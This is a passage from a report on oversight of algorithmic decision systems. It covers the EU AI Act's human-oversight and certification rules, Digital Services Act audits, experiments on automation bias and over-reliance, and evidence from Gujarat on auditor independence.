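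An ombudsman investigates complaints about public bodies, usually without charge, so a claimant who can't afford a lawyer can still seek a review. Poland's ombudsman received 52,551 applications in 2016 and examined 25,642 of them. For algorithmic systems, the power to open an "own initiative" investigation, which needs no complaint, may be more useful. An ombudsman who notices a few similar complaints can look for other people harmed by the same faulty score, including those who don't know a score was involved.

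Courts have more power, but they can act only when someone brings a case. An administrative court can cancel an unlawful decision and make the agency correct it. The OECD thinks full redress also requires courts to have the power to replace the decision with their own and to fine the agencies or officials responsible. Even then, a judge who restores one family's benefit may have no reason to ask about the 2,000 claims the software flagged that year. The family also has to find out that software was involved and sue in time.

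Data protection authorities can act without a lawsuit. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, they can demand information, ban an organisation from processing personal data and fine companies up to 4 percent of their worldwide yearly revenue. National governments must guarantee the authorities' independence. Their authority covers only personal data. They are therefore better placed to judge whether a benefits office may use a claimant's address history than to judge whether sending investigators to claimants who have moved is a sensible way to find fraud.

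Some American cities include ordinary residents in oversight. In Oakland, California, the mayor and council members nominate the nine members of the Privacy Advisory Commission, who may not have a financial interest in companies that sell surveillance technology. The commission reviews the police department's proposals for such technology before the council votes, but the council may still approve proposals the commission opposes. The commission partly fills the gap in Green's proposal, since the council hears from someone other than the department that wants the software.

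Oversight can fail badly when advisers have no power to change how a system is used. In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm, and Ofqual asked for non-disclosure agreements. Neither group had what Sterz and colleagues call causal power.

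### Three lines inside a company

Many large companies divide responsibility for risk according to the "three lines" model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors revised in 2020. The first line consists of the people who make and sell the product and manage its risks day to day. The second line consists of specialists in risk, security or legal compliance who advise the first line and challenge its decisions. The third line is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the board of directors.

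| Form | Powers | Answers to | Who pays | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product team (first line) | Changes the design | Product managers | Company | Has a launch date |
| Risk or compliance team (second line) | Sets rules, challenges decisions, sometimes blocks a launch | Senior managers | Company | Managers can overrule it |
| Internal audit (third line) | Examines the other two lines | Board | Company | Can't order repairs |
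| Board committee | Questions executives, asks the board to act | Full board | Company | Sees mostly what managers show it |
| Hired auditor | Gives an opinion | Client, under a contract | Client | Wants the next contract |
| Regulator | Inspects, licenses, fines | The law and the courts | State budget or industry fees | Often short of technical staff |

At a company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, the engineers are the first line of oversight. They test whether the program ranks equally qualified men and women alike. The risk team, the second line, tells them what gap between the two groups is acceptable and might ask why they left out applicants over fifty. The internal auditors check whether the engineers tested the version the company sells and whether the risk team's objection led to anything, usually without repeating the test themselves.

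The model deliberately keeps internal auditors, the third line, out of management decisions. If they could order a redesign, they would share responsibility for it and would be checking their own work the following year. If managers ignore a warning, the head of internal audit can instead take it to the board. This only helps if the directors are willing to listen and understand the software well enough to ask follow-up questions.

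The internal audit framework of Raji, Smart and colleagues shows what such a team might do with an AI product. It has five stages, which the applicant-ranking program can illustrate:

1. **Scoping.** The auditors compare the plans for the product with the company's stated principles and ask who could be harmed. They might question whether the company should rank applicants from video interviews at all.
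2. **Mapping.** They work out who built each part and who is responsible for it, and interview those people. They also begin a list of ways the product could fail, a technique from safety engineering.
3. **Collecting artifacts.** They gather the records that the audit needs, such as a "datasheet" on where the training data came from and a "model card" on how accurate the model is for different groups.
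4. **Testing.** They try to make the product fail, for example by submitting the same CV under two names, and rank the risks by how likely and how severe they are.
5. **Reflection.** They weigh the results against the principles from the first stage, agree a repair plan with the engineers and write a final report.

This team works so closely with the engineers that it resembles the second line more than the third. The second line is probably the right place for catching faults early, but someone else should then check whether the repairs worked.

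The board's committees are above all three lines. In US listed companies, an audit committee of independent directors has had to hire and supervise the financial auditor since 2002, so that the managers who prepared the accounts don't choose who checks them. No general rule like this covers AI audits, so a product manager can hire the firm that assesses the product. Some companies also have ethics boards, which are voluntary and have whatever powers the company gives them.

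According to the OECD, every national government body in Australia must have an audit committee with at least three members, most of whom don't work for the body. The body's head and finance chief can't be members. The committee reviews how the body manages risk and whether it has acted on audit recommendations, so the body is less likely to ignore an outside auditor's report. The national audit office may attend committee meetings as an observer.

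A regulator can usually demand documents from a company and impose penalties, whereas a hired outside auditor has only the powers granted by its contract or by the law that requires the audit. New York City, for example, requires employers to commission yearly bias audits of some hiring software. Two European Union laws cover many more uses of AI, and they divide oversight between insiders and outsiders in very different ways.

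### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act treats human oversight partly as a product safety feature, like the guard on a circular saw. The duty falls first on the provider, which develops the system, and then on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. It applies only to "high-risk" systems, which the European Commission has estimated at 5 to 15 percent of AI systems on the EU market, according to *Automation bias in the AI Act*. These are either products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, or systems for sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including hiring, education, public benefits and policing.

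*Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. The people who oversee the system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves oddly
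- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

The Act qualifies all five with the words "as appropriate and proportionate", so software that teaches spelling doesn't need the same controls as a system that ranks asylum claims.

For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, Article 14 also bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Article 14 doesn't set a number of overseers for any other use. EU or national lawmakers who consider two checks disproportionate can exempt police, border and asylum authorities, even though mistakes by these authorities can lead to someone being detained.

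Under the AI Act, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary skills. Providers, not deployers, must make overseers aware of automation bias, and *Automation bias in the AI Act* points out that a breach of this duty would be hard to prove. To show that a caseworker relied too much on a system's score, an authority has to know what the right decision would have been, which is unknown for many benefit claims.

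*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that ordinary compliance testing can't easily cover Article 14 of the EU AI Act. An inspector can press a stop button to confirm that it works, but needs an experiment to find out whether anyone would press it in time. For instance, the inspector could slip files with known errors into a caseworker's pile and count how many the caseworker catches. The Act doesn't specify such a test.

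In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act. One change weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations that provide or use AI previously had to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support AI literacy, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The separate duty to give high-risk systems competent overseers remains.

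Another change makes internal audits easier. An audit team needs data on ethnicity to check whether a score treats ethnic groups differently, but EU law strictly protects such data. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use this data to find and correct bias. The amendment extends this permission to deployers and to other AI systems, provided that other data would not suffice and the organisation deletes the protected data afterwards. It does not require organisations to look for bias.

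### Who certifies a high-risk system

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must show that it meets the Act's requirements, including those on human oversight. In some cases this takes a notified body, an outside testing organisation that a national government has approved for the job. *Article 43*, also in the European Commission's edition, sets out who needs one:

| Type of system | Who checks it before sale |
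|---|---|
| Hiring, education, benefits, policing and the other non-biometric uses in Annex III | The provider |
| Biometric system that fully follows official EU standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometric system where standards are missing or the provider has followed only part of them | A notified body |
| AI in a product under another EU safety law | Whoever that law requires |

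Under the EU AI Act, a company that sells a welfare fraud score or a program for ranking job applicants certifies itself. It follows the procedure in Annex VI, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces as *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's rules, examines its own technical documentation, and checks that it developed the system as the documentation describes. This first-party audit may be a good one, but no outsider has to see it before the product goes on sale.

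A provider can also conclude that a system with a use listed in Annex III isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk to anyone's health, safety or rights. The provider must record its reasons and register the system in an EU database, and the authorities can ask to see the assessment. The amendment kept the registration requirement but shortened the form. The provider therefore decides whether the strict rules apply and, in most cases, whether it has met them.

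A provider that needs a notified body may choose any of them, so the body has the same reason as other hired auditors to accommodate its client. However, for biometric systems intended for police, immigration and asylum authorities or EU institutions, a public supervisor takes the notified body's place. The European Commission may extend outside checks to the other uses in Annex III, but only after considering how well self-certification works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

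There may not be enough notified bodies to assess AI systems under the AI Act for some time. The testing company DEKRA announced that it was the first organisation with authority to assess biometric systems under the Act, according to Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems*. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned in May 2026 that the procedure for designating bodies under the Act might not begin until early 2027. As a stopgap, an amendment to the Act lets existing notified bodies for regulated products assess the AI in those products if they have already shown that they meet certain conditions, such as independence. These bodies must apply for full designation by 28 January 2028.

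The amendment also clarifies that adding AI to a product doesn't by itself require the manufacturer to use a notified body. If the product's own safety law lets manufacturers that follow official standards self-assess, they can still do so, as long as they also follow official standards or specifications for all of the AI Act's requirements.

Under self-certification, oversight depends mostly on public supervisors, who can inspect a system once it is on the market. National authorities supervise most high-risk systems. The European Commission's AI Office supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model. The office can demand information, inspect premises and impose fines. If a company refuses an inspection, the office can charge it up to 5 percent of its average daily revenue for each day of delay, or about €1.4 million a day for a company with annual revenue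 of €10 billion. Fines go into the general EU budget, so the office doesn't profit from imposing them.

Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain the documents the Act requires, but under the amendment they must request them from the market supervisor, which must respond without undue delay. They keep any power they have under other laws to ask the company directly.

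### When the AI Act's rules apply

None of the rules for high-risk systems applies yet. Those for the uses in Annex III were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the official standards and many national authorities weren't ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Supervisors have been able to enforce some other parts of the Act since August 2026, including its bans and transparency rules.

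Older systems have longer to comply. A company that starts selling a hiring score in November 2027 can keep selling the same design to private employers without meeting Article 14 until it changes the design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes them. These rules give vendors a reason to launch early and then leave the design alone, even though the software may need correcting.

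### The Digital Services Act's double requirement

The Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year, these companies must assess the risks their services create, including risks from the algorithms that choose what people see. They must also have an internal compliance department and hire an outside firm to audit them every year.

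*Article 41 Compliance function*, in the compliance firm Prighter's copy of the Act, gives the department unusual protection for a second-line team. The department must be independent of the people who run the service and have enough authority and resources to do its job. Its head is a senior manager who reports directly to the company's management body, usually the board, and can warn it about risks. Executives cannot remove the head without that body's approval, so the protection fails if the board agrees with them.

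*Article 37 Independent audit*, also in Prighter's copy, requires the company to pay for an outside audit. In the 12 months before the audit, the auditing firm must not have sold the company other services related to the matters being audited, and it must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. It may not do these audits for the same company for more than ten years in a row, and its fee may not depend on the result. These rules still allow the company's financial auditor to do the audit.

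The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) adds practical rules for these audits. The company selects the auditor, signs the contract and verifies that the auditor is independent and competent. It may not then influence the auditor's methods or conclusions, and it must provide whatever the auditor needs, including data, algorithms, test environments and interviews with staff. The period each audit covers must begin no later than the end of the previous one, so that there are no gaps.

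The Act largely removes the company's control over three of the six questions about an overseer's independence: scope, access and publication. The company still chooses and pays the auditor, and it can punish a strict firm by hiring another the next year. An auditor under the Act is therefore more independent than ORCAA was when it audited HireVue, which also controlled the scope, but much less independent than a state auditor.

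Internal and independent oversight are supposed to inform each other. The compliance department organises the company's part of the audit, and the auditor can see the department's internal controls and any analysis the company has made of its own risks. Someone outside the company therefore learns some of what insiders know, which an ordinary internal audit doesn't guarantee.

The auditor also bases its criteria on the benchmarks that the company uses to judge its own compliance. Suppose a platform considers its complaints system adequate if staff answer 80 percent of complaints within a month. An auditor who finds that they answer 85 percent, but thinks a month is far too long, should give the verdict "positive with comments", which means the company passes but the auditor can criticise the benchmark. If the company never thought to measure something, the auditor may not measure it either,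 which makes the independent audit less useful than it could be. Zornetta (2026) studied the audit reports of nineteen platforms and search engines and found that auditors had significant difficulty verifying the companies' transparency practices.

The auditor's overall opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Any opinion other than "positive" comes with recommendations, and the company has one month to say in writing what it will do about them. It may reject a recommendation if it explains why and describes any other steps it has taken. The reports go to the Commission, which can open its own investigation, so the auditor's lack of power matters less than it would elsewhere.

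Both European laws apply when a very large platform builds an AI system into its service. Under the 2026 amendment by the European Parliament and Council, the Commission supervises such systems, starting from the platform's risk assessment, safeguards and audit under the Digital Services Act. The Commission's first outside evidence about the AI system may therefore come from an auditor that the platform chose and paid.

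## Experiments on people who check an algorithm's advice

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that overseers be able to reject a system's output, but it can't ensure that they reject the outputs they should. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on people who work with AI, and many give participants the role of a frontline overseer. The researchers usually know the right answer to each case, so they can include some bad advice and count how often people follow it.

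### Correct and wrong overrides

An overseer's override rate counts rejections of both wrong recommendations (correct overrides) and right ones (wrong overrides), so it can't show whether the overseer helps. Researchers who study discrimination also measure gaps between groups, such as the difference between men's and women's hiring rates.

Suppose a caseworker in the invented city reviews 100 claims. For each one, a program recommends either paying or stopping payment, and it is right about 80 of them. The caseworker overrides 30 recommendations:

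| | Program right | Program wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker accepts | 62 (right decision) | 8 (wrong decision) | 70 |
| Caseworker overrides | 18 (wrong decision) | 12 (right decision) | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Although the caseworker catches 12 of the program's 20 mistakes, only 74 of the final decisions are right, fewer than the 80 the office would have got right by always following the program.

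Because this program is right four times as often as it is wrong, the caseworker has to reject wrong recommendations at more than four times the rate of right ones to improve on it. The caseworker actually rejects 60 percent of wrong recommendations and 22.5 percent of right ones, a ratio of less than three. The required ratio rises with the program's accuracy, and would have to exceed 19 if the program were right 95 times in 100.

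This arithmetic counts all mistakes equally. If the 12 mistakes the caseworker corrected would have left families without rent money, and the 18 new ones were small overpayments, the office might reasonably prefer the caseworker's 74 right decisions to the program's 80.

Overrides can also make decisions less accurate for one group than for another, even when the program is equally accurate for both. Suppose half of the claims come from people who moved recently, and the program is right about 40 of the 50 claims in each group. If movers' claims account for 14 of the caseworker's 18 wrong overrides but only 4 of the 12 correct ones, 30 of the 50 movers get the right decision, compared with 44 of the 50 other claimants.

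### How people and AI perform together

The broadest evidence comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026), who in *AutoAnalysis* pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. Only 171 of the results also covered the AI working alone. In those, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone.

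*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed more than 100 experiments on older systems and found that people and AI working together performed, on average, 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them improved performance when people were better than the AI at the task and reduced it when the AI was better.

An office that has always decided claims by hand can expect its staff to do better with a good program. For an office that already has the program and wants to know whether a caseworker improves on it, the relevant comparison is with the AI alone. That comparison is discouraging, especially since the 2026 analysis found that AI usually outperformed people on tasks that involve making a decision.

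Both averages are a poor guide to any particular office, because the experiments varied enormously and included creative work as well as decisions. For the 2026 analysis, AI agents also found and read the papers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step. An average can also hide the benefit an overseer is meant to provide. A doctor who makes a diagnostic tool slightly less accurate overall may still be worth having if the doctor catches the rare error that would kill someone.

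The 2026 analysis found better results when people and AI divided the work instead of doing the same task. In a benefits office, the program might search the records for inconsistencies while the caseworker phones the claimant to ask about them. The studies with divided work may have differed in other ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as an idea to test.

### Following wrong advice

Some of the largest effects of bad advice appear in medical experiments. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when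 the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3 percent to 45.5 percent.

So expertise helped, but the protection it gave was far from complete. The experiment had few participants, and real products may be wrong less often or in more obvious ways. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a larger simulation, with 223 healthcare professionals, that had broadly similar results. Correct advice made their decisions much more accurate, and wrong advice made them less accurate than with no advice.

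The effort of correcting an error also affects whether people correct it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 American adults to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. In some versions, participants had to correct any figure they flagged as wrong, and they made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. Participants' attitudes to AI mattered even more than the design of the task, and those who were sceptical of AI found more of the errors than those who liked it.

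The experiment used a short online task with a clear right answer, and nobody's benefits depended on it. However, many offices create the same incentive when they require staff to justify every override in writing but not acceptances. An office could remove the difference by asking for a sentence of explanation either way, although that would slow down the easy cases.

People don't always give in to bad advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with members of the general public. Participants made an identification by themselves, saw advice from an AI, and could then change their answer. The rates of switching to a wrong answer were only 9.0 and 3.9 percent in the two groups. The design covers errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong information, but not errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system gave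 no warning. In a benefits office, errors of omission would include fraudulent claims that staff miss because the score didn't flag them.

### Biased advice and biased overseers

Lawmakers often count on human overseers to prevent discrimination, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers do so. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each participant made twelve choices, each between two applicants for a job or a loan.

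The applicants were real people. Those seeking jobs had earlier added up numbers for five minutes, and those seeking loans had decided how much of an investment to pay back. The professionals earned more if they picked applicants who had done well on these tasks. About a third of the professionals chose without any AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

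The warning made little difference, because participants followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they had favoured women. The fair AI removed this preference but didn't reduce bias based on nationality. The generic AI led participants to discriminate against women and Italians.

However, even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, and on average those with AI earned no more than those without it. Participants' own preferences still influenced their choices, whichever AI they had. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the main problem as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. The combination is worse than either problem alone, because people rejected a lot of useful advice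 and were still influenced by the AI's bias.

In interviews afterwards, 13 of the professionals said they saw their role as representing their employer's perspective and did not want to challenge company guidelines. One would expect this from an insider, given Sterz and colleagues' condition of fitting intentions. Interviewees also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

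The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. That conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment was limited. It used adding up numbers as a crude proxy for doing a job, and participants saw only six facts about each applicant, whereas a real recruiter can read a whole CV and meet the person.

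*BiasLab* (2026) cites a hiring experiment that found much stronger compliance. People advised by a race-biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90 percent of the time, while people without AI chose equally across groups. The difference between 55 and 90 percent is a good reason not to quote a single figure as the rate at which people follow AI.

One explanation for such differences is selective adherence, or following advice mainly when it fits what one already believes. Three earlier experiments on public decisions, cited by Gaudeul and colleagues, tested for it. Participants saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform and other evidence that contradicted it. They did not follow an algorithm's prediction more than a human expert's, so there was no sign of automation bias. But members of the public were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher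 belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person.

The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no such selective adherence. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers suspect the scandal made officials more alert to bias. If so, officials can learn to watch for discrimination, but one experiment can't show how long the effect lasts.

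Police officers also seem to prefer advice they already agree with. In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) showed Dutch officers recommendations from a mock predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Such officers may reject a bad recommendation that looks odd, but they will probably also reject a good one that corrects their own prejudice.

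Ben Green and Yiling Chen ran experiments in which people predicted whether defendants would get into trouble again. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, reports that in the 2019 results, people who saw a risk score predicted better than people who didn't, but still much worse than the score alone. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants were more inclined to agree with the algorithm when it rated a black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk.

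These were online participants with no power over anyone's freedom. Other laboratory studies of risk scores found weaker effects. In a 2019 study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, people changed their prediction in only 7 percent of cases after seeing the algorithm's. They had already committed to an answer, and they knew that the algorithm was right only 68 percent of the time.

### Trials with real decisions

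Real decisions are harder to study because the right answer is often unknown. If a judge requires cash bail, nobody learns what the defendant would have done after an unconditional release. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* with a randomised trial of 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. In each case, a judge decided between cash bail and release on a signature, which required no deposit. In about half of the cases, chosen at random, the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a score based on age and criminal history, and the recommendation based on that score.

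Randomisation solves much of the problem of the unknown answers. Suppose judges decide 1,000 cases with the score and 1,000 without it. A bail requirement is unnecessary if the person would have behaved well without it. Researchers can't count unnecessary requirements directly, but each group should contain about the same number of people who would behave well. If judges release 600 of these people without bail in the group without the score and 620 in the group with it, the score must have prevented about 20 unnecessary bail requirements, whatever the total number is. Researchers can observe the opposite error, releasing someone who then misses court or commits a crime, in both groups.

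In the real trial, the score made no significant difference to the judge's error rate. The judge agreed with the recommendation in 75.5 percent of cases after seeing it, but would have agreed in about 70 percent anyway. The figures for defendants whom the score recommended for cash bail are especially useful:

| Score recommends cash bail | Judge requires bail | Judge releases on signature | Share released |
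|---|---|---|---|
| Judge doesn't see the score | 149 | 195 | 57% |
| Judge sees the score | 173 | 162 | 48% |

The first row shows that most of the "overrides" in the second row were ordinary disagreement between a judge and a formula, and that the score moved the judge's decisions somewhat towards bail. The second row alone could make the judge seem more independent of the score. The researchers also found no reliable sign that the judge overrode the score in the right cases.

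The judge still did better than the score alone, which would have required unnecessary bail much more often. This is an exception to Green's point that agencies buy algorithms because they predict better than staff. When the person predicts better, the safest design may be to leave the algorithm out, and doing so in Dane County would have caused no measurable loss.

The results come from interim data and, as Grimon and Mills (2025) point out in *Better Together?*, from a single judge. *Man and machine* still treats the trial as the most rigorous evidence on court risk scores, and finds little sign in the wider research that judges rely too much on the scores. *Triage Score* (2026) uses another randomised trial of the PSA, in Utah, to compare judges alone, judges with the score and the score alone.

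Grimon and Mills have the best evidence that people and an algorithm can do well together, from a trial they ran on 4,681 cases in an American child protection agency. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For a random set of families, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years. Teams didn't have to consult the score, but they did in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could.

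Children in the families with a score had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The workers didn't simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Notes from their meetings suggest that with the score, they didn't have to piece together a family's history and could discuss what had changed at home. The workers also investigated fewer black children with low scores, without a detectable rise in harm.

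Some of this evidence is weaker than the main result. Differences in harm between groups of children halved, but the change was not statistically significant, and only 4 percent of the children were black. The agency couldn't legally let the algorithm decide alone, so Grimon and Mills had to estimate how it would have performed. They think workers who had the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone.

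These workers had several advantages over participants in most laboratory studies. They knew things about the family that the algorithm didn't, they understood what went into the score, and they had to explain their decisions to colleagues. A caseworker who reviews a hundred flagged files alone doesn't get the benefits of group discussion. But the trial didn't test group discussion separately, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from it.

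### Remedies for automation bias

The simplest remedy is to have people judge a case before they see the advice. In the first of two experiments by Agudo and colleagues, 150 people in Spain read witness statements and judged whether three defendants were guilty. An AI gave correct advice on the first two cases and wrong advice on the third. On the third case, people who saw the advice before judging were less accurate than people who had already given their own verdict. Participants in one of Green and Chen's experiments were also most accurate when they made a prediction, saw the algorithm's, and then could revise their own.

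Requiring caseworkers to reach their own view before they see the score probably helps, but the evidence is mostly from laypeople, and participants in Agudo's first experiment saw wrong advice only once. Doing this for every file also loses much of the speed that the office bought the program for. The office could limit the rule to cases where a mistake would do serious harm.

Judging first is a cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people think before they can accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and Malaya (2021) tested three such designs on 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Taken together, the designs made people less likely to follow wrong advice than simply explaining the advice did, but people who enjoy hard thinking benefited most.

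*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) notes that forcing functions also made people less willing to follow correct advice, and that overall, people using them did no better than people without AI. In the example of the 100 claims, the caseworker catches more of the 20 mistakes but also rejects more of the 80 right recommendations. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing functions did not reduce bias from the AI's recommendations.

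Explanations have a mixed record. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI help, compared with working alone, when the AI's advice came with an explanation. But explanations had no effect on the Dutch officers' trust, and the European professionals picked up the generic AI's bias even though the screen displayed how much gender and nationality counted towards each grade. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out from scratch, which may be why results differ.

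For a fraud score, "second address: 14 Hospital Road" would pass that test because a caseworker can look up the address in a minute. "Address history: 31 percent of score" would fail because it describes the program accurately but gives the caseworker nothing to check.

A warning about bias may work better than a general explanation. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, had 48 people without legal training make parole decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. With the chart, participants showed significantly less bias over sex and ethnicity than when they decided alone, but the improvement over plain AI recommendations was marginal. The researchers had balanced the recommendations in advance, so much of the gain may have come from the fair advice rather than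 the chart. They had also generated the bias figures at random, so the experiment tested how people react to a warning, not whether a true warning helps them find real errors.

Training people on known errors could plausibly help, but the direct evidence for it is weaker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that early experience with a system strongly affects how people use it later. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment began with ten correct suggestions, which may have taught them to trust the rest. An office could do the reverse and start new caseworkers on old files where the score was wrong. Too many of these files might teach caseworkers to distrust good recommendations, so the office would have to measure afterwards how often they overrode good recommendations as well as bad ones.

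Paying people for accuracy seems to make little difference. Beck and colleagues offered some participants a bonus and found no consistent effect. Accountability to another person might do more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it among the factors that appear to affect how large and persistent automation bias is, but this is much less specific than a tested procedure. An overseer who must defend decisions to a reviewer may look at the evidence more carefully, or may decide that agreeing with the computer is easiest to defend. Which of these happens probably depends on whether the reviewer examines accepted recommendations as well as overrides.

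### Whole systems and outside overseers

Nearly all of these experiments give one person or one small team one case at a time. They therefore can't show whether an audit team with data on all 50,000 claims would notice that the program flags recent movers six times as often as everyone else. Whether a caseworker passes or fails these tests also doesn't show how good the office's audit team is or whether the program keeps flagging the wrong people.

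The Joint Research Centre's experiment comes closest to testing a repair of the whole system, because the researchers corrected the AI before any professional saw its recommendations. Removing gender from the program eliminated the gender gap, while warning people who used the generic AI did not. But because the researchers made the correction themselves, they didn't test whether a company's own staff would have noticed the bias or persuaded managers to accept the fair AI, which was less accurate, at about 85 percent against 92.

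The participants also had little to lose by disagreeing with the AI. None of the experiments compared an employee with an outsider, or involved either of them reporting a fault that would lose the organisation a contract.

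## Evidence on who chooses and pays the auditor

The strongest causal evidence that independence changes what auditors report comes from outside computing, in an experiment on polluting factories in Gujarat, India. Studies of supplier factories, car inspections and financial accounts have weaker designs but mostly support the same conclusion.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many industrial plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. From the start, the regulator certified auditors and could decertify them for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

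But each plant still chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480), although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors can't have taken all the measurements. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it reviewed them mostly as a formality.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. It covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. The researchers picked about half of the plants at random for a new system and left the rest in the old one:

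| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays? | The plant, at a price it negotiates | A central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Who rechecks the readings? | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeat a random 20 percent without notice |
| Does accuracy affect pay? | No | In the second year, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half |

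The colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. Late in the second year, they also rechecked a sample of plants in the old system without warning those plants' auditors. The researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements.

In the old system, the auditors' readings bore little relation to the colleges' readings. The legal limit for particles in smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit, with 73 percent in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found only 19 percent in that band and 59 percent over the limit. The auditors seem to have picked numbers that would pass without looking too good. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings in the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit.

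The new system made such false readings 80 percent less likely, but auditors still reported 39 percent of particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the colleges' readings.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, this is a drop of about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit of 30. Many plants were so far over the limit that they could cut their pollution by this much and still break the law.

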